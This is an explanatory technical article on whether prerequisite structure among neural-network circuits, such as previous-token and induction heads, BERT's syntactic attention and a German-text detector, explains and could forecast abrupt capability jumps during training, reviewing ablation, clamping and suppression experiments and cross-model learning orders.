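# Prerequisite structure in how neural networks acquire capabilities, and whether it can forecast abrupt jumps

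## What does it mean for one capability to be a prerequisite of another?

Prerequisite structure is the idea that a neural network acquires some abilities only after others because the later ones need something the earlier ones supply. This may explain why networks often show no sign of an ability for thousands of training steps, then gain it within a short stretch. If an ability needs several parts, and each part does little on its own, we would expect a long period with no visible progress followed by a jump. Geneticists call a similar pattern epistasis, where the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present, and their mathematics might help to predict the jumps.

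A capability here means something a model can do, judged by its performance on a stated task. The question of whether one capability is a prerequisite of another combines five separate questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

### Training, circuits and two kinds of jump

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out random. A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next: about 0.7 if the model gave it an even chance, about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step $t$ the training program computes the slope of the loss $L$ with respect to all the weights $\theta$ and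 moves them a little way downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Nobody writes the abilities in. As CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains, programmers specify how the network learns from data and leave open how it will produce the results.

The gradient for a weight measures how a small change to that weight would affect the loss if every other weight stayed the same. Training therefore does little or nothing to develop a part of the network that helps only in combination with another part that does not exist yet. This is the basic reason to expect prerequisites.

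Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and can test each one later. They can also repeat a run with a different seed, the number that fixes its random choices, to see how much of a result is due to chance.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position, and each layer updates those numbers by adding to them. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for every earlier position, then brings over a weighted average of the information from those positions. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation.

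The circuit that copies repeated phrases is a good example. Suppose a story introduces Orla Pennick, and "Orla" appears again two pages later. A model that can copy will predict "Pennick", even if the name never appeared in its training data. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how two layers do this. A previous-token head in the earlier layer adds information to the position of "Pennick" that the token before it was "Orla". At the second "Orla", an induction head in the later layer matches on that information and raises the probability of "Pennick". Without the earlier layer, the induction head would have nothing to match, because "Pennick" and the second "Orla" start with no information in common.

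Copying may itself be a step towards few-shot learning, where the prompt gives a few worked examples (countries with their capitals, say) and the model has to complete a new one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, meaning a model's use of material in its prompt. That would include few-shot learning. The example therefore has two candidate links, one from the previous-token head to copying and one from copying to few-shot learning.

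People use "emergence" for two kinds of jump. A capability can emerge during a single training run, between two checkpoints of the same network. It can also emerge across model sizes, when small models lack it and separate, larger models have it. CSET gives three-digit addition as an often-cited example of emergence across sizes, though researchers dispute how much of such jumps is due to the way they score the task.

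A prerequisite claim is about what happens within a single training run, so it doesn't directly describe differences between model sizes, since a small model is not an earlier stage of a large one. Jumps during training and jumps with model size can still be connected. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracks tasks in models with 405,000 to 151 million weights, and the larger models acquired the hard tasks in fewer steps. If every run stops at the same step, a task that only the larger models learn in time will look like a jump with size.

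### Five claims and their tests

Let A be the earlier item and B the later one.

| Claim | What it asserts | Experiment that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A appears before B | Score A and B at every checkpoint, over several seeds |
| Head start | Learning A reduces the data B needs | Train one network on A and then B, another on B alone, and compare |
| Formation | With A blocked during training, B fails to form or forms late | Suppress A while the network learns, with a control run that suffers an equal but unrelated disturbance |
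| Use | With A removed from the finished model, B breaks | Ablate (disable) A in the final checkpoint, and random parts for comparison |
| Design | People composed B out of steps that include A | Read the definition of the task |

Only the formation claim makes A a prerequisite in the sense that matters for how networks develop. The other four are easier to establish.

The order in which capabilities appear is the easiest to check and to over-interpret. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) studied seven models of the Pythia family, which has public checkpoints, and found that induction heads appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task a prompt demonstrates, appeared near step 16,000, and some of them had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt only conjecture that the copying done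 by induction heads prepares the network for few-shot learning, because a network may also learn a simple mechanism before an unrelated complex one. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* checks for this problem by testing whether an internal measure that predicts which tasks are learned first still does so among tasks of similar difficulty.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that give a network one part of a circuit in advance and measure whether it learns faster. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to find the label that went with a matching image earlier in the sequence, which takes the same kind of circuit as copying. In some runs, they clamped parts of the computation to ideal values from the first training step. Clamping the whole previous-token part shortened the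 jump in performance from 200,000 iterations to about 75,000. But the comparison network could build this part itself, and did, so the result doesn't show what would happen to a network that couldn't.

Earlier training can speed up later learning through something other than the skill the experimenter had in mind. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), networks stuck on a plateau learned an in-context strategy quickly once they received weights from a network that had been learning a different strategy. Only weights from the middle of the donor's training helped, not those from early or late checkpoints. The transferred weights contained circuitry that both strategies use, and a behavioural test of the donor might not have shown when that circuitry was present. Sometimes earlier training looks necessary rather than just helpful. *Why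 Do Animals Need Shaping?* (2024) notes that animals sometimes never learn a complex task unless a trainer teaches them the components first. Even then, the comparison is between two training schedules, neither of which prevented the learner from acquiring a component.

The usual experiment in circuit research is to ablate parts of a finished model, which shows what that model relies on. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a model of 51 million weights to recall a code word that appeared earlier in the text, a task closely related to phrase copying. Switching off four heads cut accuracy from about 96% to about 20%, while switching off four others in the same layer had no effect, so the trained network relied on those first four. But when Xu repeated the training with six seeds, all six networks learned the task and each used different heads. No particular set of four was therefore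 necessary for the ability to form.

A negative result can also mislead, because other components may compensate for the one removed. Singh and colleagues found that removing any one of the eight heads in their second layer lowered performance by at most about one percentage point, because the remaining heads compensated. Some backups become active only after the main components are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method for finding them, which removes the main components and then looks for others whose removal now hurts performance. Whether B "breaks" can also depend on the scoring. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* by Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), models that lost their token-by-token copying heads paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word, which a test of exact wording would count as a failure but a test of meaning might not.

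Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that intervening on a component at test time shows whether the network needs it then, but not whether the network needed it to learn.

A task's design describes the task, not how a network performs it. People can describe copying as a composition of three steps: find the earlier occurrence of the current token, move forward one token, and output that token. But a network can complete a second "New" with "York" from frequency alone, without taking these steps, which is one reason to test copying on random tokens. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that composite tasks emerge after their component tasks "most often". Since there are exceptions, a task's design does not fix the order of learning. Some of the regularity may also be arithmetic. A model that gets each of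 two independent steps right 70% of the time gets both right 49% of the time, so it passes a 50% threshold on each step before it does on the whole task.

### Blocking the earlier part during training

The direct test of formation is to interfere with A while the network learns. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) used this test to examine whether few-shot learning depends on copying. They trained a model with a billion weights and left out of the loss every token that it could have predicted by copying from an earlier matching pair. This excluded 31.7% of tokens and left little training signal for copying. At step 5,000 the model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, against 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control run that left out equally many tokens at random scored 93.5%, so copying fell because of which tokens were left out, not how many.

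The ability to do few-shot tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt nevertheless emerged at about the same time in both models. In ordinary training, the jump in copying comes early and has looked like a prerequisite for such tasks, but here the ability emerged without that jump coming first. The block on copying was incomplete, since one head still matched repeated sequences strongly. The result therefore suggests that these tasks do not require full-strength copying, though they may still require a weak form of it.

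There is better evidence for the link from the previous-token head to copying. One-layer transformers cannot pass information from one head to a later one, which naturally blocks the link, and they never develop the in-context learning that deeper models do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Olsson's group changed the architecture to supply the previous-token information directly. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and in deeper models the jump came earlier. The network therefore needs the information, and a previous-token head is one way to get it.

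"Forms late" also needs a threshold. When Singh and colleagues silenced seven of the eight second-layer heads throughout training, the network still learned the task almost perfectly, but the jump came later. That delay alone doesn't make the seven heads prerequisites. A delay counts as evidence of a prerequisite when it clearly exceeds the usual variation between random seeds.

### When the finished circuit no longer needs what helped it form

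What a network needs to form a capability can differ completely from what it needs to use it. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, trained small transformers on associative recall, in which the network sees pairs of keys and values and then has to give the value for one of the keys. To help the attention heads, they added a learned preference for tokens at certain distances, whose strength they could reduce to zero.

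Networks trained without the aid reached about 9% accuracy. Networks that kept it throughout training reached 77%, but fell to about 10% when the experimenters turned it off at the end. In other runs, the aid stayed at half strength for 600 steps, faded out over the next 450, and was absent for the rest of the 3,600 steps. Those networks scored 73% without it. An ablation study of these trained networks would find no aid to remove, even though the circuit did not form without it in the time available. Cutting the aid abruptly at step 1,050, when the fade would have ended, gave only 29%.

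The same experiment gave the opposite result on another task, where the trained networks depended on an aid that they hadn't needed in order to learn. The task was to fit a linear function from examples in the prompt. When networks had trained with the aid, removing it roughly doubled their error, from 0.066 to 0.130. Networks trained without it from the start did nearly as well as the aided ones, with an error of 0.072.

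These networks are tiny, the largest with about 265,000 weights, and their tasks are artificial. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) also reports a removable scaffold, in a different kind of network that updates a memory as it reads a sequence. The scaffold is a modified way of reading that memory, which helps during training. The experimenters gradually removed it over the last 30% of training, leaving standard networks, and 12 of 16 runs finished above 95% accuracy.

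### Why forecasters care

Suppose B needs two parts, and two checkpoints both score zero on B. The first has neither part, and the second lacks only one. Testing their behaviour on B cannot distinguish them, but measuring the parts can, and it shows that the second is the one to monitor for a jump in B. Such a warning would be useful because, as CSET explains, a dangerous capability that arrives suddenly and without notice leaves no time to prepare.

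When one capability regularly appears before another, the first can also serve as a warning of the second, as long as training resembles the runs that showed this order. In the experiment by Şahin and colleagues, a forecaster who relied on a sudden rise in copying to signal few-shot learning would have had no warning, because the few-shot abilities arrived on time without that rise. Evidence about formation would justify the more valuable forecast that B will not appear while A is missing, but only if the network has no other route to B.

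Networks can show internal signs of a capability before the capability appears. Nearly all the demonstrations so far are retrospective, as Barez and colleagues note. Researchers worked out the mechanism in the finished network, then searched the saved checkpoints to find when it had begun to form.

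## Which capabilities have been shown to need an earlier circuit?

Only two capabilities have strong evidence of needing an earlier circuit, both in models that are small by current standards. Copying a repeated phrase requires information about which token came before which, and previous-token heads normally supply it. The language model BERT judges grammar less well when training prevents its attention heads from linking grammatically related words. In other cases, a capability depends on a circuit in the finished network but developed without it. One model came to rely heavily on a German-text detector to continue German phrases, but it had learned to continue them before it used the detector at all.

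### How an induction head copies

Take the five tokens "Orla", "Pennick", "waved", "and", "Orla". The model has to predict the sixth, and the useful guess is "Pennick".

An attention head computes three things from the list of numbers at each position: a query, a key and a value. The query at position $i$ encodes what information would be useful there, the key at position $j$ encodes what that position can be matched on, and the value is what the head carries away if there is a match. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

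$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key. The head then adds the weighted average of the values to position $i$.

The previous-token head works in an earlier layer. At every position it puts nearly all its weight on the position just before, and it writes a description of that token into the current position. Each position then holds its own token plus a note:

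| Position | Token | Note from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orla | (no earlier token) |
| 2 | Pennick | follows "Orla" |
| 3 | waved | follows "Pennick" |
| 4 | and | follows "waved" |
| 5 | Orla | follows "and" |

The induction head, in a later layer, computes its query at position 5 from the token there, "Orla", and its keys from the notes. Only the note at position 2 contains "Orla", so $q_5 \cdot k_2$ is large and position 2 receives most of the attention weight. The value at position 2 comes from the token there, "Pennick", so the head copies "Pennick" to position 5 and makes it more likely as the next token.

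A single layer cannot do this, however long it is trained, because the key at position 2 has to depend on the token at position 1, but each key in the first layer depends only on the token at its own position.

Researchers score heads for this behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention weight, across the second copy, on the position just after the current token's first occurrence.

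A previous-token head may also be useful without an induction head, for example in joining the pieces of a word that the tokenizer split. Şahin and colleagues suggest this as one reason such heads can form even when training gives little reward for copying. When they inserted the output of a layer with trained previous-token heads into a network with random weights, the highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect was small, but the heads that responded most were also among the five best at the end of ordinary training. So once previous-token heads have formed, some random heads already match slightly on their output, and gradient descent can strengthen them.

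### Supplying the missing information

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson's group at the AI company Anthropic, followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, which shows how much the model gains from the extra context. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, then rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. This means that the model at first gave the right token at most about 16% more probability at the later position, and then about 50% more.

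The rise happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, in models of every size that had more than one layer. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. Olsson's group called this the phase change. The timing alone proves little, because most of the models trained on the same tokens in the same order, and something in the data might have triggered both events. A few small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change, which makes that explanation less likely.

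The group then altered the architecture. In an ordinary head, the key at position $j$ depends on what is stored at position $j$. In their "smeared key" version it is a mixture:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1, and each head learns its own $\alpha$. When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is near 0, the key for "Pennick" comes from "Orla", and one head in one layer can do the whole task. As section 1 described, with this change one-layer models acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, and deeper models acquired it sooner.

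This is a clean test of formation because the change adds only one number per head. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still use it as their example of causal evidence that no finished checkpoint could provide.

Olsson's group rated the evidence from the smeared key as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where other mechanisms might contribute. To test separately whether trained models use induction heads, they removed the heads from small models without feed-forward layers, and almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They ran no ablations on their largest models.

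Later work has narrowed the claim mainly by re-examining the measure. Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying during training, then recomputed the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens using only tokens that could not be predicted by copying. On this measure, the ordinary model showed no sudden rise, and its curve was statistically indistinguishable from that of the model with suppressed copying. The jump reported in 2022 was therefore largely a jump in copying, which greatly helps a model predict repeated text. The function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt had linked to few-shot learning also developed under suppression, and the model relied on them. Şahin's main results come from one seed, although two further runs and a larger 2.8-billion-weight model showed similar trends.

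This evidence is consistent with the claim that copying depends on previous-token information, but not with the strong claim that in-context learning in general depends on copying.

### Clamping one part at a time

The smeared key supplies one part of the circuit. Singh and colleagues used the clamping experiments from section 1 to find which of the circuit's steps delays the others. Each sequence showed the network two labelled images and then a third to label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them did not help.

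Without any clamp, the network's accuracy soon plateaued at 50%. The network had learned to answer with one of the two labels shown, but not how to choose the correct one. Accuracy then rose to 99.99% as the induction circuit formed.

| Parts clamped | Left to learn | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention of a previous-token head | The writing of the notes, matching, label copying | Nearly the same as with no clamp |
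| Whole previous-token part | Matching and label copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Label copying | Previous-token part and matching | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token part and label copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| Previous-token part and matching | Label copying | Smooth exponential decline |

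Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits interact: one writes the notes, one matches the query to them, and one copies the label to the output. The network learned any one of them smoothly, or nearly so, when the other two were already in place. The plateau and the sharp drop came from learning them together. Earlier work had concentrated on the matching and treated the copying as easy.

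Giving the network a perfect attention pattern for the previous-token head made almost no difference, so the lack of that pattern was not holding the network back. Researchers often track this pattern to follow the circuit's progress.

A toy model explains why parts that learn smoothly alone can produce a plateau together. Suppose the output is a product of three learned numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the right answer is 1. The loss and its slope with respect to $a$ are

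$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -bc\,(1 - abc)$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, the slope has a magnitude of about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already at 1, it is 0.9, and $a$ learns ninety times as fast. Singh and colleagues used lists of numbers instead of single numbers, but the effect is the same. Each part learns slowly while the others are small, but no part has to come first, unlike in the simple picture where B can begin only after A forms.

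It also means that the part of the circuit that limits learning can depend on the training data rather than on the circuit's design. Singh and colleagues found that increasing the number of image classes made only matching harder to learn, while increasing the number of labels made only label copying much harder. Both changes delayed the jump in the full network, so the delay alone would not show which part caused it. Even less is settled for natural text. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) starts from the observation that nobody knew exactly when or why induction heads form there.

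The clamping runs test the effect of having a component work from the start of training, not how that component forms. The setting was also very small, with only one active head in the second layer during these runs. In the full network, three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each alone was enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads to perform better than chance, so several heads may share the role of "the previous-token head".

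A later paper, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, supports the division into three using an even simpler model, a two-layer transformer reduced to 19 adjustable quantities. Three of these grew large during training. One made each label attend to the item before it, one matched the final item to the right label, and one output that label. Ablating the other quantities either had no effect on the emergence of the induction head or made it slightly faster. On this task, at least, the three parts did not depend on anything else in the network.

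### Does the previous-token part come first?

If the parts speed each other up, we should measure their order rather than assume it. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this for two Pythia models in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, using 32 of the 154 public checkpoints. They trained a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity inside all 32 checkpoints with one shared list of features. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that responds to a recognisable kind of input, such as plural nouns. The crosscoder gives each feature a strength at every checkpoint, which shows when the feature grows and declines.

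In the larger model, which has 6.9 billion weights, researchers identified 230 features that responded to the previous token and 827 that responded to the kind of repetition that induction heads work on. The previous-token features arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and the induction features mostly appeared later, between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

This fits the account from 2022, but it is evidence only of order. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in the same family of models much earlier, near step 1,000. Both results can be right, because Ge and colleagues looked at features in one middle layer, not at attention heads. A head may start copying early while features associated with repetition keep developing long afterward, so the late date from Ge and colleagues does not show when copying emerged.

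The order could also reflect differences in complexity rather than prerequisites. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate 100 features for complexity on a scale from 1 to 5, and the more complex ones tended to peak later. The correlation was 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing. Even this weak tendency could put some unrelated pairs in the order that a prerequisite would produce.

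They also ran a causal test of whether the network uses these features. Removing a few dozen features disrupted performance on tasks such as subject-verb agreement ("The teachers near the desk *are*"), and keeping only a few dozen was enough to restore it. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb. Different features contributed most at different points in training, so the network rebuilt the ability while already using it.

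Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, tested three steps of copying separately: the link to the previous token, the matching and the final transfer. The link to the previous token became usable first. In one comparison, it was usable in two training runs, but only one of them had made much progress on matching. So the link can be usable for some time without the matching.

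The same researchers also trained models with 160 million weights on identical examples in different orders. Starting with examples that exercised the whole relation, then moving to examples that concentrated on matching, worked better than mixing the two kinds or reversing the order. The benefit appeared in predicting text overall, and mathematics and code in particular, but not web pages. This is head-start evidence about the order of teaching, because a network that sees its data in a worse order still learns.

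Some evidence suggests that previous-token heads may also depend on the induction heads that use their output. *Patterning* (2026), by Wang and Murfet, changes how much weight training gives to tokens associated with the induction pattern, in a model with three million parameters and with four seeds for each setting. Reducing the weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and increasing it made them form earlier and more strongly. Previous-token heads changed in a similar way. They may develop less when no later head uses their output, as we would expect from the toy model. But the change in weighting may also have removed a direct reason for both kinds of head to form, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

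In trained models, the link is visible but hard to measure well. Xu removed eight previous-token heads from a Pythia model with a billion weights, and its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences fell from 4.05% to zero. Removing randomly chosen heads left it at 4.40%. In OLMo 1B, accuracy fell from 1.00% to zero, while it was 2.20% after random removals. Both drops are in the expected direction, but the models could barely do this version of the task to begin with.

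A stronger ablation would also show little about how the circuit formed, because the heads in it change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) checked every head at successive checkpoints in three models of this size. The set of induction heads at formation overlapped with the final set by only about a third. In OLMoE, the two heads most selective for the induction pattern at formation had selectivity ratios of 165 and 156. These ratios had fallen to 3 and 1 by the end of training, so ablating the finished circuit would have missed both heads.

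### Grammar in masked language models

The best-known case outside copying is grammar. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. In "The gardener pruned old roses", the most useful words for guessing "roses" are "pruned" and "old", its grammatical partners. During training, some attention heads specialise in particular grammatical links, such as those between verbs and their objects or between adjectives and nouns. The researchers called this syntactic attention structure and measured it by how often a specialised head's strongest connection was the correct grammatical one.

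They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence of each pair is acceptable. The model passes a pair if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so random guessing scores about 50%.

With three different seeds, the structure appeared abruptly, during a steep drop in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The jump in the grammar score followed immediately. Up to this point the evidence is of order. To test formation, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

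$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss on hidden words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two linked words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises the structure and a negative one rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps were as follows, where GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks on which the model receives some further training:

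| Syntactic attention structure | Loss | Grammar (BLiMP) | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Under permanent suppression, neither the structure nor the grammar score showed a clear jump, and the model missed the last part of the improvement. It still learned some grammar. Its score of 0.67 is well above chance and keeps about 70% of the ordinary model's margin over guessing. Because the jump was missing, Chen and colleagues called the structure necessary for grammatical ability, which is too strong if it means that the model learned no grammar without it. They acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the necessary information.

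It is unclear how much of this effect is due to the structure itself. The penalty discourages attention to exactly the words that are most informative, so it might harm the model in ways that have nothing to do with specialised heads. None of the four kinds of run in the table controlled for this by penalising attention to equally many unrelated pairs of words, though Şahin and colleagues ran a similar control in their copying experiment. Chen and colleagues do have one good piece of evidence against this worry, which is that when they used the penalty to change when the structure appeared, the jump in grammar still came after it.

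Across 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, those with more of the structure were not better at grammar. Rewarding the structure did not raise the grammar score either. Grammar could still depend on the structure if a model needs only a certain amount of it, since all 25 models may have had enough. In the runs that rewarded the structure, the grammar jump began before the structure had finished growing, as expected if there is such a threshold.

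This experiment comes closest, among those on language models, to meeting the definition of a prerequisite, because B forms poorly when A is suppressed. It used only one architecture, with three seeds per setting.

### When an early structure gets in the way

Suppressing the structure for only 3,000 steps gave the lowest loss, 1.75 compared with 1.77. This small gain was statistically significant, but not in longer runs. The grammar score differed by no more than its error.

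The effect of suppression depended heavily on when the penalty was lifted. Under suppression, the loss had a separate early drop at around step 6,000, when the model learned another strategy for using context. Lifting the penalty before that point made the structure form sooner and more strongly than in an ordinary run. When the penalty stayed on well past that point, the structure never appeared abruptly. Lifting the penalty while the other strategy was forming gave the worst results on every measure.

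So the structure that supports grammar also competes with something else worth learning. Chen and colleagues connect this with simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to settle on simple solutions early and then neglect better ones. This complicates forecasting, because the early appearance of a prerequisite is a good sign for the capability that needs it but may be a bad sign for another.

In the experiment by Şahin and colleagues, the model with suppressed copying did better than the ordinary model on few-shot tasks when the answer did not appear among the examples, averaging 22.1% over 34 tasks against 15.1%. It did better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a significant difference. An ordinary model that has learned to copy sometimes copies a label from the prompt when it should produce a new one.

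*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* describes a case in which a prerequisite disappears but the circuit that depended on it remains. Two-layer networks first learned to find an image's label in the prompt, using an induction circuit. With much more training, they switched to a hybrid strategy that uses image-label pairings stored in the weights, but only when the correct label is also in the prompt. The second layer hardly changed during the switch. When the experimenters put its final weights into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved much as they had before, except during the initial plateau. The change was in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. The second-layer induction heads kept copying labels, but they no longer received previous-token information.

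### Parts that combine without a jump

A capability that depends on earlier parts can also develop slowly, even though prerequisites are supposed to explain sudden jumps. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a Pythia model with 70 million weights. One of its neurons is active on German text. In the finished model, neurons in later layers continue common German token sequences only if the German neuron is active.

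Fixing the German neuron at its average value on English text more than doubled the finished model's loss on a set of three-token German sequences. The researchers had picked sequences for which the neuron mattered, so the size of the effect is not typical, but the model clearly relies on the neuron for those sequences.

The checkpoints show that the model did not need the detector to learn the sequences. It learned both at around checkpoint 10, and until about checkpoint 30 disabling the detector had a negligible effect on its performance on them. The model's reliance on the detector then grew steadily. On German text in general, disabling the detector raised the loss by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by over 10% at checkpoint 100.

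Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, meaning one built from components that already exist. The components come first by definition, so their order is not evidence of how networks learn in general. It is more informative that the components were combined gradually, and that combining them did not improve performance on the sequences beyond what the model had achieved earlier. Why the network connected them is unclear, but the researchers speculate that the connection keeps text in other languages from triggering the German sequences.

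The simultaneous start is limited evidence of a connection, because much of the model's ability in both English and German arrived at around checkpoint 10. Quirke and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to the warm-up, an initial period in which the size of the training steps gradually increases. This can make unrelated abilities appear together. During training, 229 neurons became good German detectors, but most lost the ability within about five checkpoints.

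The contrast with copying suggests that a jump is more likely when the parts of a circuit are of little use until they are combined. The German detector was useful alone because it made common German words more probable, and the circuits for German sequences were useful alone too. Each could therefore form separately, and connecting them later changed little. In the induction circuit, matching and label copying do almost nothing for the task until the other parts are there, and this is the case in which Singh and colleagues found the plateau.

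## Do different language models learn skills in the same order?

Different language models learn skills in broadly the same order, at least when the skills are simple and a skill counts as learned once a model reaches a fixed accuracy. Models from different developers usually learn to copy before they form plurals, and to form plurals before they translate. This is only weak evidence that the early skills are prerequisites of the later ones, because every model would learn easy tasks before hard ones even if no task helped with any other. Models also tend to learn composite tasks, which chain simpler tasks together, after their components for purely arithmetical reasons.

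### The implicit curriculum hypothesis

The circuit experiments in section 2 each followed one or two capabilities. Liu and colleagues followed 91 tasks at once, and in April 2026 they proposed the implicit curriculum hypothesis: language models acquire skills in a stable order, and the order reflects how complex skills are composed from simple ones. Let $t_i(m)$ be the first checkpoint at which model $m$ exceeds a chosen accuracy on task $i$. The hypothesis has three parts:

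1. Components come no later than composites. If task $i$ is a component of task $j$, then $t_i(m) \le t_j(m)$.
2. Models agree on the order. For any two models, the rank correlation between their orders is clearly above chance.
3. Tasks that look alike inside the model have similar learning curves. If the vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ that summarise the model's internal activity on two tasks are similar, then the distance between the two curves of accuracy over training is small.

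"Component" refers only to how Liu and colleagues built the tasks, so the first part connects section 1's claims about design and order and doesn't cover formation.

The 53 simple tasks include capitalising a letter, forming a plural, translating a word and naming a country's capital. The 38 composites chain such steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING" by forming the gerund and capitalising it. Only an exact answer counts. The models have between 410 million and 13 billion weights and come from four families with public checkpoints: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints of each model over the first trillion tokens of training, except for the Pythia models, whose training runs end at 300 billion. They describe nine models, but their table of correlations also includes Pythia-2.8B, which makes ten models and the 45 pairs they report.

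### How closely the models agree

A rank correlation is 1 when two models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. With a threshold of 80% accuracy, the correlations ranged from .64 to .93, with a mean of .81. Copying and simple questions about pronouns came first, followed by changes between upper and lower case, then plurals and gerunds, then translation. Multi-step arithmetic and other hard tasks came last.

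Size seems to matter at least as much as model family. The order in which OLMo-2 1B learned skills was closer to that of Pythia-1.4B (.92), which was trained on different text, than to that of OLMo-2 13B (.72). The order observed in small models may therefore predict the order in large ones less well than the average of .81 suggests.

Two models can also appear to learn skills in the same order because they fail at the same tasks. Liu and colleagues tie all the tasks that a model never learned for last place. Suppose that two models face ten tasks, that neither ever learns five of them, and that they learn the other five in unrelated orders. The five failures each get rank 8, the average of ranks 6 to 10, and the expected rank correlation is about .86. With only two shared failures, it is still about .49. How much this inflates the real correlations depends on how many tasks both models in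 a pair fail. They could share many failures, because 14 of the 38 composite tasks involve reversing a word, and accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training.

In *Coupled Scaling*, Wang (2026) reanalysed the learning curves that Liu's group had released for four models. Wang avoided this problem by counting only pairs of tasks that both models had learned, at different checkpoints. Pairs of models agreed on which of two unrelated simple tasks came first between 58% and 87% of the time, depending on the threshold, compared with 50% by chance. So models share an order among the tasks they learn, but for simple tasks that order is less consistent than a correlation of .81 might suggest.

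The agreement also weakened when Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed accuracy threshold with a relative one, which counts a skill as learned once the model reaches a given fraction of its own best score on that task.

| When a task counts as learned | Mean rank correlation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reaches 50% | .86 | .60 to .96 |
| Accuracy stays at 80% for three checkpoints in a row | .79 | .60 to .96 |
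| Accuracy reaches 50% of the model's best | .53 | .09 to .87 |
| Accuracy reaches 80% of the model's best | .50 | .08 to .77 |

Liu and colleagues reply that relative thresholds don't measure competence. A model whose best score on a task is 10% would pass a threshold of half its best score at just 5%. Fixed thresholds lie above chance for every task, so they may mark the point where the underlying computation begins to work, and that point would be what models have in common.

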